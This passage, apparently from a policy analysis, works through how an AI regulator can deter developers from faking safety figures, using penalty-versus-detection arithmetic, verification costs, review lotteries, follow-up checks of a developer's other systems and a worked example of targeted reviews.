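Weak penalties are the bigger problem. Suppose faking costs nothing and no honest improvement would bring the same benefit. A developer that is caught loses the benefit and pays a penalty. The detection rate needed to stop it is then:

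benefit / (benefit + penalty)

If the penalty for gaming is nine times the benefit, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the penalty and benefit are equal, the regulator needs a 50% chance, and without any penalty it needs 100%. Lotteries and occasional checks therefore do little to deter gaming when the worst outcome for the developer is an ordinary review.

A 100% verification rate is more realistic when there are few developers. At $20,000 a check, verifying the main safety figures for ten flagship models would cost $200,000, less than one intensive review. Verifying them for all 200 systems would cost $4 million, about as much as 13 intensive reviews, so the regulator would have to choose which of the less important systems to check.

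The regulator can also punish a false report by checking the developer's other systems. If ten developers have 20 systems each and the regulator assigns five reviews by lot, each developer has about a 40% chance of having at least one system picked. A false report found on one system could then trigger checks of the other 19, which might hurt the developer more than a modest fine. But this mainly deters developers that fake many reports. If a developer fakes only one, the chance that the lottery picks that system is only about 3%.

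Equalised checks are harder to apply to so few companies. Das and colleagues assume that no single player is large enough to affect the overall pattern of claims, which isn't true of a developer with a tenth of the systems. The regulator can also give less weight to signals that are easy to fake, require a minimum of evidence and choose the evaluators itself. These measures suit the current situation better because they don't depend on fines, but they do require access. If a developer can refuse a check without penalty, the regulator should at least respond to a refusal by moving the system up the list for review.

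In the worked example, suppose the regulator assigns 15 reviews using a signal with a correlation of 0.5, assigns 3 at random, and spends the money for the other 2 on 30 checks. If developers hide nothing, it finds 5.5 problems, one fewer than with pure targeting. If developers would hide half of the faulty systems without checks, pure targeting finds about 3.2 problems. The combination finds 5.5 if the checks stop the hiding, and 2.9 if they don't.
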